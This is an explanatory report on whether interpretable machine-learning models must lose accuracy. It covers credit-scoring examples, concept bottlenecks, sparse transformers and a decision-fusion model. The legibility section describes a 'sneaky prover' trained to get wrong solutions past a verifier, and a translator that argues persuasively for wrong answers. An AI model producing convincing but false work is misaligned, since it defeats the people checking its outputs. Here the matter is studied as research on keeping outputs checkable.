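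Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compare models on loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Boosted trees were right on 72.3 per cent of test cases and an eight-layer neural network on 72.2. A single tree with seven leaves reached about 72 per cent, and a generalised additive model (GAM) with 11 variables reached 72.3. The models used the data very differently. When the team scrambled an outside agency's risk estimate, the error measure rose by 18 per cent for the boosted trees but by 1 per cent for a readable two-layer model. FICO had released the data for a contest on explaining black-box models, and according to Rudin and colleagues, its organisers believed that no accurate interpretable model existed.

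### Why noise favours simple models

Many Rashomon sets may be large because outcomes are noisy. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe four steps from noise to simplicity:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable. Take a model that is wrong on 10 per cent of cases. If 20 per cent of the outcomes flip at random, its error rises to 26 per cent, and the variance of a single right-or-wrong result rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
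2. Training error then becomes a worse guide to error on new cases.
3. An analyst who checks models on held-back data notices the problem and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are good, so the analyst has a better chance of finding one that is simpler still.

The team proved parts of this path and tested the rest. When they added noise to four real data sets, the CART trees that did best on held-out data were shallower. Across 19 data sets, the share of good models shrank as trees grew deeper or linear models used more variables. On 12 data sets, adding noise raised the average number of good trees of a fixed depth.

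The fourth step counts a model as good if it comes close to the best model in its own class, so a class can have a high share of good models and still predict badly. The evidence that the simpler class predicts well has to come from the held-back data in step three. Semenova and colleagues say that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets is "mostly supported by experiments".

Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, calculated how strong the effect is when each outcome flips with probability ρ. A model whose error on clean data is e then has a noisy error of

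ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

Noise therefore shrinks the difference between any two models by the factor 1 − 2ρ. If a complex model leads by four points on clean data, it leads by only two when a quarter of the outcomes flip. Now suppose the analyst minimises error plus λ for each rule, as CORELS does. Dividing the noisy objective by 1 − 2ρ shows that, on average, the analyst is really minimising

clean error + λ/(1 − 2ρ) × number of rules.

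At ρ = 0.25 the penalty doubles, so with λ = 0.01 an extra rule must reduce clean error by two percentage points instead of one.

This kind of noise does not change which model is most accurate, so an analyst with unlimited data and no penalty on complexity would still choose the complex model. Noise helps simple models because data are limited, or because the analyst already prefers simple models and gives up less accuracy to get one. Boner and colleagues report that trees with four to ten leaves matched black-box accuracy on eight data sets about reoffending and credit.

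The amount of noise also depends on what the bank records. A borrower's illness is noise if the bank has no record of it, but an application letter that mentions the illness could make a resulting default predictable. A model that uses the letter's text might then be more accurate than any rule list that uses only the original variables.

### When simplicity costs accuracy

A simple class of models is less accurate than a complex one when it cannot express an important pattern. Suppose half of the bank's applicants earn a monthly salary and half earn most of their income at harvest. Within each half, equal numbers choose monthly and yearly instalments. Applicants whose instalments match their income repay 90 per cent of the time, and the others repay 10 per cent of the time. A decision tree with four leaves that splits on both variables correctly predicts repayment or default for 90 per cent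 of applicants.

A GAM without pairwise terms gives one score to the type of income and another to the type of instalment, and predicts repayment if their sum is positive. To get all four combinations right, it would need

salary + monthly > 0 and harvest + yearly > 0,

salary + yearly < 0 and harvest + monthly < 0.

The two sums in the first line add up to a positive total for all four scores, while the two in the second line add up to a negative total for the same scores, which is impossible. So the GAM can get at most three combinations right, for an accuracy of (90 + 90 + 90 + 10)/4 = 70 per cent.

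More data cannot close this 20-point gap, though more noise would narrow it. If the repayment rates were 60 and 40 per cent, the tree would be 60 per cent accurate and the GAM 55 per cent. The example does not contradict the Rashomon argument, because no additive model is close to the tree, so the first assumption fails. It also does not show that interpretability itself reduces accuracy, since the tree is readable and adding one pairwise term to the GAM would close the gap. A loss of accuracy would be harder to avoid if the pattern involved ten yes-or-no variables and changing any one of them reversed the prediction, because a tree would then need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves.

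Dziugaite and colleagues identify another advantage of complex classes when there is little noise. If a complex class contains a model with almost no error, the class's estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples. With 100 times as much data, the bound on estimation error then falls by a factor of 100 instead of 10, so the complex class soon loses its main disadvantage.

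Their last example concerns computing time. Suppose the true rule for lending has the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)", where each letter is a yes-or-no fact about the applicant. A person can read such a rule, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can reliably learn rules in this three-term form in a reasonable time as the number of variables grows. An algorithm can efficiently learn an equivalent rule written as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "A or C or E". With 20 variables there are up to 64,000 possible conditions of that kind, so the equivalent rule may be unreadable.

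That is a worst case. On real tabular data, Billa and colleagues found that searching for the best small tree took up to 100 times as long as growing an ordinary one. Finding the seven-leaf tree for the FICO data took 8.1 seconds, which is short enough to be practical for a bank.

### Work on Rashomon sets in 2025 and 2026

Rudin argued in 2025 that the Rashomon effect "nullifies" Breiman's Occam dilemma on noisy problems. She allowed that the effect may be weaker where outcomes are nearly certain, as in recognising a chair in a photograph. She also wrote that neural networks had made no progress on noisy problems "because they can't." The pretrained networks that now lead the TabArena benchmark are evidence against that claim. A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that some simple model has nearly the lowest error, but a complex model may still be slightly and consistently more accurate.

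Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, present an algorithm that finds almost all the good small trees for a data set, using orders of magnitude less time and memory than earlier methods. An analyst can then search these trees for one that meets other requirements, for example that a missed payment never improves an applicant's chances. The full set of good neural networks is generally infeasible to compute, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines only the good networks that particular training procedures produce.

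Having many good models also means that a decision about a person can depend on which model is used. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) considers predictions of reoffending, where equally accurate models can disagree about the same defendant. A formula from Semenova and colleagues gives an upper limit on how often this can happen. If the lowest error is 28 per cent and θ is one point, good models can disagree on up to 43 per cent of cases on average. With the same θ and a lowest error of 2 per cent, the limit is 8 per cent. Noise makes a simple model easier to find, but it also allows more arbitrary decisions, and choosing a readable model does not remove the arbitrariness.

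When no simple model is good enough for every case, an analyst can combine one with a black box. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) studies trees that classify easy cases and pass hard ones to a black box. Passing on more cases raises accuracy but leaves fewer predictions that a person can follow. In the first example, the bank could keep its two rules for 90 groups and use a black box for the other 10. Because the tree selects which cases to pass on, the loan officer can always see why a case went to the black box.

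### What the theorems leave out

In these theorems, "simple" refers to a mathematical property, such as having few leaves, few variables or a low polynomial degree. In the random-sample theorem, it means only that the model comes from a smaller class, which may not contain any model a person could read. The pattern that needs 1,024 leaves, on the other hand, might fit in one sentence, "Lend if the number of 'yes' answers is even." Dziugaite and colleagues avoid defining interpretability by letting someone mark each model as interpretable or not. But the marks must be fixed before training, and they cannot differ between users or between individual predictions.

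The theorems also measure only the model's error, not that of the person who uses it. With 20 per cent noise and three loans per group, the bank's two models are each right on about 74 per cent of applications. A loan officer who knew the 10 groups where the two rules fail, and overruled them only there, would be right on 80 per cent. The table's wrong entries might be harder to anticipate, because they depend on which loans were in the sample. But an officer who overruled the rules in groups where they were right would do worse than either model alone, and the theorems can't be used to predict which would happen.

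## The cost of interpretability in image and language models

Generalised additive models (GAMs) do well on tabular data partly because each column already means something. A loan officer can read a curve for income. For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a GAM would fit a curve to each of the three colour values at about 50,000 pixels. The pixel in row 90, column 112 shows a wing in one photograph and sky in the next, so its curves would mean nothing to a reader and predict almost nothing.

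A model that adds up one score per word has a similar problem with text. It must give "The borrower paid early, not late" and "The borrower paid late, not early" the same total because they contain the same words.

A model of images or text therefore has to combine its raw inputs into features before a person can interpret them, and deep neural networks combine them in ways nobody can follow. Results on tabular benchmarks don't show how much accuracy an interpretable image or text model would lose. Researchers have to build the interpretable parts themselves, and much of the dispute is about whether those parts work as labeled.

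### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from an image, such as "curved beak" or "red wing", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made such models from ordinary image networks by giving one layer exactly one unit per concept. If g turns the image into concept scores and f turns the scores into a label, then

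prediction = f(g(image)).

In one version, the computer trains both parts together by minimising

label error + λ × concept error.

With a small λ, the concept scores can stop measuring the concepts they are named after if that improves label prediction. Another version trains g on the concepts first and then fits f to g's output, so the label doesn't influence the concept scores.

For birds, f was a weighted sum, which a person can read, but g remained a deep network. A birdwatcher can see that the model detected a curved beak, but not how, and can overrule it if the beak is straight. Replacing some of the model's wrong concept scores with the correct ones raised its accuracy well above a black box's. These corrections came from the data set, not from people looking at pictures.

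Without corrections, the effect on accuracy depended on the task. On knee x-rays, the bottleneck predicted the severity of arthritis from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. Its typical error was 0.418 grades, slightly better than the black box's 0.441. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, the black box was wrong 17.5 per cent of the time, and the bottleneck 19.9 per cent when its parts learned together and 24.3 per cent when g learned first. A likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that radiologists use those ten concepts directly to grade the x-rays, so the concepts leave out little that matters.

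Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, argue that a gap is inevitable when the concepts are incomplete, as they usually are. Suppose 20 of the 200 species form ten pairs, and the two species in each pair have identical concepts. Even with perfect concept scores, the model can only guess within a pair. If all species are equally common, its accuracy cannot exceed 95 per cent, however much data it has.

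Designers can close the gap with a side channel, which carries extra information from the image to the label without passing through the concepts. The prediction then depends partly on values that don't correspond to any named concept. Debot and Marra measure this dependence by switching the side channel off and counting how many predictions stay the same. They found that leading models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. Some models need a side channel even when the concepts are complete. For example, if f is a weighted sum, it fails when the label depends on whether two concepts match, for the same reason that a GAM without pairwise terms failed on the bank's salary and harvest borrowers.

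A side channel does not reliably make up for a missing concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a test on artificial pictures of robots in which the concept list left out the shape of the feet. Models with side channels could in principle have recovered the shape from the picture. One did encode it, but in a form that its final stage could not use on new types of robot. Correcting the models' concept scores usually raised accuracy when the concept list was good, but could lower it when the list had been generated automatically.

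The quality of the underlying networks also matters. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) used concepts that the language model GPT-3 had suggested from the class names. A vision-language model, a network trained to match images with text, scored how well each concept fitted each image. The comparison model was a black box that fed the same image network's output directly into a weighted sum.

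| Data set | Image network | Source of concept scores | Black box, accuracy | Concept bottleneck, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 (objects) | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 91.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet100 (objects) | ResNet-50 | SigLIP | 91.3% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet100 (objects) | Perception Encoder | SigLIP | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| Places365 (scenes) | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 47.3% | 35.4% |

The loss ranges from half a point to 12 points. Some of the improvement came from training the bottleneck to imitate the black box's outputs, which raised its accuracy in the first row from 82.3 per cent. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports an even smaller loss for a method that selects a short list of concepts without human labels. The method matched or beat a black box on most of six image data sets and came within two points on the others.

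### Whether the concepts do the work

High accuracy is weak evidence that a concept bottleneck works as intended, because a model can be accurate for reasons unrelated to its concepts. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and one common design still classified more than 85 per cent of ImageNet100 correctly.

The reason is simple algebra. In that design, both stages are linear. If e is the image network's output, A the matrix that turns it into concept scores and B the matrix that turns those scores into labels, then

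B(Ae) = (BA)e.

The product BA is itself a matrix, so the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are called. To prevent this, the team put a non-linear step inside the concept stage. Accuracy with random words then fell by roughly 25 points, to about 60 per cent. Guessing would get 1 per cent, so the scores for random words evidently still carried plenty of information about the label.

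Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, looked for such leaks in the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained classifiers only on the concepts that annotators had marked in each photograph, not on the image itself. The best classifier identified the correct species in only 37.5 per cent of cases, whereas concept bottleneck models often exceed 70 per cent. The annotations are noisy because only one person marked each photograph, so 37.5 per cent is not a strict ceiling. But the gap is large enough that it is unclear where the rest of the accuracy comes from.

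One source is the labels. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow photograph is labelled "black wings", even when the wings are hidden. These labels agree with the annotators' marks for about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs, yet models predict the labels with about 95 per cent accuracy. To reach that accuracy, a model must recognise the species and infer the hidden concepts from it, although it was meant to infer the species from the concepts.

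Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the image each concept score could use. With the whole image, a simple classifier could identify the species from the concept scores 72 per cent of the time. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the figure fell to 43 per cent, close to what the human annotations support. Even with these patches, scores for concepts about the body, wings and tail came mostly from the head, which is the easiest part to identify a species by.

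They also blurred the relevant part of the bird in images given to a concept embedding model, a popular design with a side channel. The concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by an average of only 0.034, but the predicted species changed in 19 per cent of cases. Someone inspecting the scores would see almost no sign of what had changed the prediction. Correcting the scores could also make predictions worse. If the "curved beak" score really tracks the species, the final stage has learned to use it as evidence about the species, and will wrongly treat a correction based on the beak alone in the same way.

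These audits make the tradeoff for images harder to estimate. Some bottlenecks are nearly as accurate as black boxes, but part of their accuracy comes from information that their concepts do not describe. The models that come closest to using only visible concepts lose much more accuracy, at least on this data set, where the concepts are incomplete and the annotations are poor.

### Weight-sparse transformers

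Concept bottlenecks leave most of the network opaque. A more ambitious approach is to make the network's internal connections readable. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, contains many units joined by weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each unit responds to many others and may help represent many unrelated concepts.

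In November 2025, a team at OpenAI tried removing most of the connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code as follows:

1. Update all the weights, as in ordinary training.
2. In each table of weights, keep the largest ones and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat, keeping fewer weights each time until the network reaches the intended sparsity.

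In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it well. They froze every other unit at its average value, so that it carried no information about the code being continued. The remaining units formed the circuit for that task, and the team measured its size by counting the non-zero weights connecting them.

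Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled the circuit for a task and left the rest of the network intact, performance on that task collapsed.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where the model uses it.

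Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake. One model determined how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers expected a very long list to dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same error.

At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. When the team enlarged the model and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, the circuits became smaller and the predictions improved. Larger models therefore offer better combinations of capability and interpretability.

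Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore have to accept a much weaker model. Better methods could reduce the difference, but modern chips are built for dense calculations, and the team thinks this kind of sparse network will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. They had also not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

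A person may not be able to understand a circuit even if it is small. The researchers chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and still spent about a day on each. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ran a broader test. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when the removal mattered, and checked the rule on new text. On their strictest measure, about 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed, compared with 10 per cent in another sparse model and 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description that passes this test.

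### Steerling-8B

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow. The company Guide Labs reports the opposite for its own design. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer near its output. The model scores each possible next token, a word or part of a word, as

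score = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual.

The known concepts are about 33,000 topics and tones that Guide Labs labelled automatically in the training text. The model finds about 100,000 more by itself, and the residual holds whatever the concepts don't capture. Because the score is a plain sum, a user can see exactly how much each concept added and turn a concept up or down without retraining the model.

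Guide Labs reports in its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that its interpretable language model performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Its technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, puts the model within roughly 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. All these figures come from the developer. They do not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differ in training data and methods.

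The technical paper makes a better comparison between smaller models trained with and without the concept layer, over a more than thousandfold range of computing power. Guide Labs reports that the layer reduced performance slightly and that this loss did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the labelled concepts more accurately and routed more of their output through the concept layer. If other groups can reproduce these results, they would be good evidence against a tradeoff that grows with scale. But Guide Labs loses far less performance than OpenAI's team partly because it makes far less of the network readable. The concept layer holds only 4 per cent of Steerling's parameters, and the transformer that calculates the concept scores is still a black box.

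The main objection is that the labelled concepts may not determine the output. Training rewards the model for concept scores that match the labels, but a model could learn to produce matching scores while computing its output mostly by other means. Guide Labs reports in response that more than 84 per cent of the contribution to each token passes through the concept layer, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

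This is evidence that the model's predictions do not depend mainly on the residual. However, the 84 per cent includes concepts the model discovered as well as the labelled ones. It also does not show whether a score labelled "legal language" carries only information about legal language, and the scores in the bird models carried other information too. A useful check would be to train a version with shuffled labels, much as Tapli and colleagues did with random words, and see whether it performed any worse.

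### The legibility tax

People can also check a language model's answer by reading the solution it writes, without looking inside the network. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, distinguish a legible solution, which lets a reader verify the answer, from an explanation, which describes how the model reached it. A student's tidy proof is legible in this sense even if the student first guessed the answer.

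The OpenAI team trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers showed contractors solutions from different stages of training and gave them 45 seconds to judge whether each one was correct. The contractors judged the early solutions reliably but were slower and less accurate on the later ones, especially for problems the model often got wrong.

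To keep solutions checkable, the team set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns two roles. As a helpful prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. As a sneaky prover, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

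The next verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions and has to learn to spot subtler errors. The helpful prover, in turn, has to write solutions that this verifier can tell apart from the sneaky ones.

After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. The prover was much more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60 per cent for the prover and about 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness.

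Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how much better people get at catching errors. Suppose the more accurate model makes 20 errors on 100 problems and a reader misses half of them, so 10 wrong answers get through. The legible model makes 40 errors, so the reader would have to catch 30 of them, or three in four, to let through the same number. The balance could change if readers had unlimited time, since the contractors had 45 seconds, which probably made hard-to-read solutions look worse than they would to a patient reader.

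Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the model's own reasoning from the proof it shows to others. Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then kept it fixed. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's final answer.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent. In Kim and Lee's own reproduction, a model trained with Kirchner and colleagues' method was right 22.3 per cent of the time. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the reproduced model had to write its checkable solution without any hidden reasoning beforehand. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. The models were also small and old, including a 2023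 version of Llama.

The translator also has to argue for the solver's answer when it is wrong, as it was on 43 per cent of the problems. The training penalises it for making those arguments especially convincing to the verifier, but they might still persuade a human reader. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and better organised, but did not test whether people could check them more accurately.

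## A formal model of a person and a machine deciding together

When a person makes the final decision, a model's solo accuracy matters less than the accuracy of the person and model together. Using a mathematical model of such a team, Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?* that a person makes fewer errors with an interpretable model than with a black box. Kush Varshney was at IBM Research and his four coauthors were at Syracuse University, where Pramod Varshney had long studied how to combine reports from radars and other sensors. The mathematical model treats the machine and the person as two sensors.

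### How a less accurate model can make a better team

Suppose half of a bank's applicants would repay a loan and half would default. The bank's black box outputs only "yes" (will repay) or "no", and it is right for 80 per cent of each group. The loan officer interviews every applicant and forms a favourable or unfavourable impression, which is right 70 per cent of the time, whether the black box is right or wrong.

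To combine the two, the officer needs to know how strong each piece of evidence is. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the answer is yes / probability of the evidence if the answer is no.

The black box outputs "yes" for 80 per cent of people who would repay and 20 per cent of people who would default, so its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A favourable cue has a ratio of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. A "no" and an unfavourable cue have the inverse ratios, 1/4 and 1/2.33. Because repayment and default are equally likely at the start, and the output and the cue are independent within each group, an ideal officer multiplies their ratios and lends if the product is above 1.

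If the black box outputs "yes" and the cue is unfavourable, the product is 4/2.33 = 1.71, so the officer should still lend. If the black box outputs "no" and the cue is favourable, the product is 1/1.71, so the officer should refuse. An ideal officer therefore always follows the black box, so the team is right 80 per cent of the time and the interviews do not improve its accuracy.

Now suppose the bank uses a clear model with a third output, "unsure". It gives the correct answer in 60 per cent of cases, "unsure" in 30 per cent and the wrong answer in 10 per cent. If it had to guess in the unsure cases, it would get half right, so its accuracy alone would be 75 per cent. Its "yes" has a ratio of 0.6/0.1 = 6. Its "unsure" is equally common in both groups, so its ratio is 0.3/0.3 = 1 and the decision depends only on the cue.

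| Machine's output | Officer's cue | Combined likelihood ratio | Ideal decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, "yes" | favourable | 4 × 2.33 = 9.33 | lend |
| Black box, "yes" | unfavourable | 4 / 2.33 = 1.71 | lend |
| Clear model, "yes" | favourable | 6 × 2.33 = 14 | lend |
| Clear model, "yes" | unfavourable | 6 / 2.33 = 2.57 | lend |
| Clear model, "unsure" | favourable | 1 × 2.33 = 2.33 | lend |
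| Clear model, "unsure" | unfavourable | 1 / 2.33 = 0.43 | refuse |

The officer follows the clear model when it gives an answer and follows the cue when it does not. The team's accuracy is

0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.81.

The clear model is five points less accurate than the black box alone, but its team is one point more accurate.

The size of this effect depends on how often the model is unsure and how good the cue is. If the model outputs "unsure" in a share u of cases, and the officer gets a share r of those right, then

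team accuracy − solo accuracy = u × (r − 0.5).

In the example, the gain is 0.30 × 0.20, or six points, slightly more than the five points lost in solo accuracy. If the cue were right only 60 per cent of the time, the gain would be three points. The clear model's team would then be right 78 per cent of the time, and the bank would do better with the black box. These figures assume that the officer weighs the evidence perfectly.

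### The 2018 model

Varshney and colleagues describe this kind of teamwork in general terms. The correct answer, Y, is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The machine has one observation, X₁, such as the loan application, and the person has another, X₂, such as the interview. They reach a decision in three steps:

1. The machine computes the likelihood ratio of its observation, Λ(X₁) = P(X₁ | Y = 1) / P(X₁ | Y = 0).
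2. It compares this ratio with k − 1 thresholds and sends the person U, the number of the level into which the ratio falls, from 1 to k.
3. The person multiplies the likelihood ratio of U by the likelihood ratio of X₂ and decides by whether the product exceeds a threshold, which is 1 when yes and no are equally likely.

The second step is quantisation, which replaces a continuous score with one of a few levels. With k = 3 and thresholds of 1/2 and 2, for example, the machine would send "no" for ratios below 1/2, "unsure" for those from 1/2 up to 2, and "yes" for the rest. The person learns only the level, not the exact ratio, so a "yes" carries the same weight for a very safe applicant as for one just above the threshold.

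In this model, a black box has two levels because it sends only its verdict, while an interpretable model has three or more. Varshney and colleagues justify this by noting that a decision tree or a set of rules divides cases into groups, much as thresholds divide the range of a score. They count post-hoc explanations as interpretable for the same reason.

They do not claim that every added level makes a model more interpretable. People can take in only so much information, so a machine that sent thousands of levels would no longer resemble a readable model. They cite an estimate that computers can exchange billions of bits per second and people only hundreds. They acknowledge that their definition counts a black box as interpretable if someone divides its score into three levels.

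The model makes the idealised assumptions that the machine and the person both know the exact probabilities, as if they had learned from unlimited data, and that the person combines the evidence perfectly. It also assumes that the two observations are independent given the answer, so that among people who would repay, for example, a strong application does not make a good interview more likely. Varshney and colleagues conjecture that their conclusion would hold without this last assumption, but they do not prove it.

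But they need no assumption about how good the person's observation is. It can be much noisier than the machine's and can come from an intuition that nobody could record as data.

### Chernoff information

Varshney and colleagues compare machines with different numbers of levels using Chernoff information, which the statistician Herman Chernoff introduced in 1952. It is the fastest rate at which the probability of error can fall as someone makes more observations to tell two possibilities apart.

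Let pⱼ be the probability that the machine sends level j when the answer is yes, and qⱼ the probability when the answer is no. Someone who sees only this message should choose whichever answer makes it more likely. If yes and no are equally common, the probability of error is

½ × [min(p₁, q₁) + min(p₂, q₂) + … + min(pₖ, qₖ)].

For the black box, this is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.20. For the clear model, it is ½ × (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.25. These are the solo error rates from the example.

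The minimum is awkward to work with when there are many observations. Nielsen (2011), in *Chernoff information of exponential families*, explains the usual way round this. For any two positive numbers a and b, and any λ between 0 and 1,

min(a, b) ≤ a^(1−λ) × b^λ.

Replacing each minimum in this way gives an upper limit on the error of ½ × S(λ), where

S(λ) = p₁^(1−λ) q₁^λ + p₂^(1−λ) q₂^λ + … + pₖ^(1−λ) qₖ^λ.

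With n independent observations of the same kind, the limit becomes ½ × S(λ)ⁿ. The best limit comes from the λ that makes S(λ) smallest. Chernoff information is minus the logarithm of that smallest value:

C = −log [minimum of S(λ) over λ between 0 and 1].

The error after n observations is then at most ½ × e^(−nC). By Chernoff's theorem, no decision rule can achieve a faster exponential rate. *Applications of Information Theory* (2016) states the theorem as a limit, with −(1/n) × log(error) approaching C as n grows under the best possible rule.

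In the example, yes and no are mirror images, so the best λ is ½ and each term of the sum is the square root of pⱼqⱼ. For the black box,

S = 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.800, so C = 0.223.

For the clear model,

S = 2 × √(0.6 × 0.1) + 0.3 = 0.790, so C = 0.236.

Suppose the bank could get many independent reports about the same applicant. Each extra report would multiply the upper limit on the error by 0.800 if it came from the black box and by 0.790 if it came from the clear model. After 50 reports, the clear model's limit would be about half the black box's.

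### Why merging levels loses information

Varshney and colleagues' first theorem holds that a team has higher Chernoff information when the machine sends more levels. The proof starts from the fact that a coarse message is a fine message with some levels merged. Suppose the clear model's designer removes the third level, so the model outputs "no" whenever it would have output "unsure". The probability of "no" is then 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 if the true answer is yes and 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 if it is no.

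The main step is an inequality. If two levels have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under yes, and q₁ and q₂ under no, then

(p₁ + p₂)^(1−λ) × (q₁ + q₂)^λ ≥ p₁^(1−λ) q₁^λ + p₂^(1−λ) q₂^λ.

The left side is the merged level's contribution to S(λ), and the right side is what the two levels contributed separately. At λ = ½, merging "unsure" and "no" raises the contribution from √(0.3 × 0.3) + √(0.1 × 0.6) = 0.545 to √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.600. The rest of the proof follows from this:

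1. Merging levels can never reduce S(λ), whatever λ is.
2. The smallest value of S(λ) therefore cannot fall either, so C cannot rise.
3. Since the person's observation is independent of the machine's, adding it multiplies S(λ) by a factor that depends on λ but not on the number of levels. The finer message therefore keeps its advantage when the person's evidence is included.

In the example, merging reduces the Chernoff information of the machine's message from 0.236 to 0.170.

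The two sides of the inequality are equal only if the merged levels have the same likelihood ratio. A person would then give both levels the same weight, so distinguishing between them is useless. Varshney and colleagues state a narrower condition for equality, that each p equals the matching q. This does not affect their result, because their levels cover different ranges of the likelihood ratio, so any two levels the machine uses have different likelihood ratios.

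Their version of the third step also needs a small correction. They add the Chernoff information of the machine's message to that of the person's observation, but this sum is correct only when the machine and the person have the same best λ, as they do in the bank's symmetrical example. Nielsen (2022), in *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*, proves that each pair of distributions has a single best λ, but different pairs can have different ones. Comparing S(λ) at every λ, as above, reaches the same conclusion without the sum.

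A third detail matters more, because it means the proof does not cover the comparison between two levels and three. The proof uses levels of equal width on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that the larger number of levels is a multiple of the smaller. Going from two levels to four splits each level in half and keeps the threshold at 1/2, but going from two to three replaces that threshold with ones at 1/3 and 2/3. If every applicant scored either 0.4 or 0.6, the two-level message would separate the two groups perfectly, while the three-level message would put everyone in the middle level.

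Varshney and colleagues write that the other cases need only more bookkeeping. This holds when the designer can choose the thresholds freely, and so can keep the old threshold and add a new one, but not when the levels must have equal width.

The argument also works for a bank that fixes the share of good applicants it will refuse and then tries to approve as few bad ones as possible. Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the answer is yes, then replaces Chernoff information. It is 0.83 for the black box and 0.90 for the clear model, so the clear model is better on this measure too.

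### From the long run to a single decision

Varshney and colleagues use Chernoff's theorem as their second theorem. Their third, which they call a direct consequence of the first two, is that a team makes more errors when the machine sends two levels than when it sends more than two.

But Chernoff's theorem describes what happens as observations about one case accumulate without limit, whereas the loan officer has one message and one interview. The rankings can differ, as the example shows:

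| Machine | Solo accuracy | Chernoff information of its message | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, two levels | 80% | 0.223 | 80% |
| Clear model, three levels | 75% | 0.236 | 81% |
| Clear model with "unsure" reported as "no" | 75% | 0.170 | 75.5% |

The clear model's message has more Chernoff information than the black box's, but someone who had only the clear model's message would decide less accurately than someone who had only the black box's. Higher Chernoff information therefore does not guarantee fewer errors on a single case.

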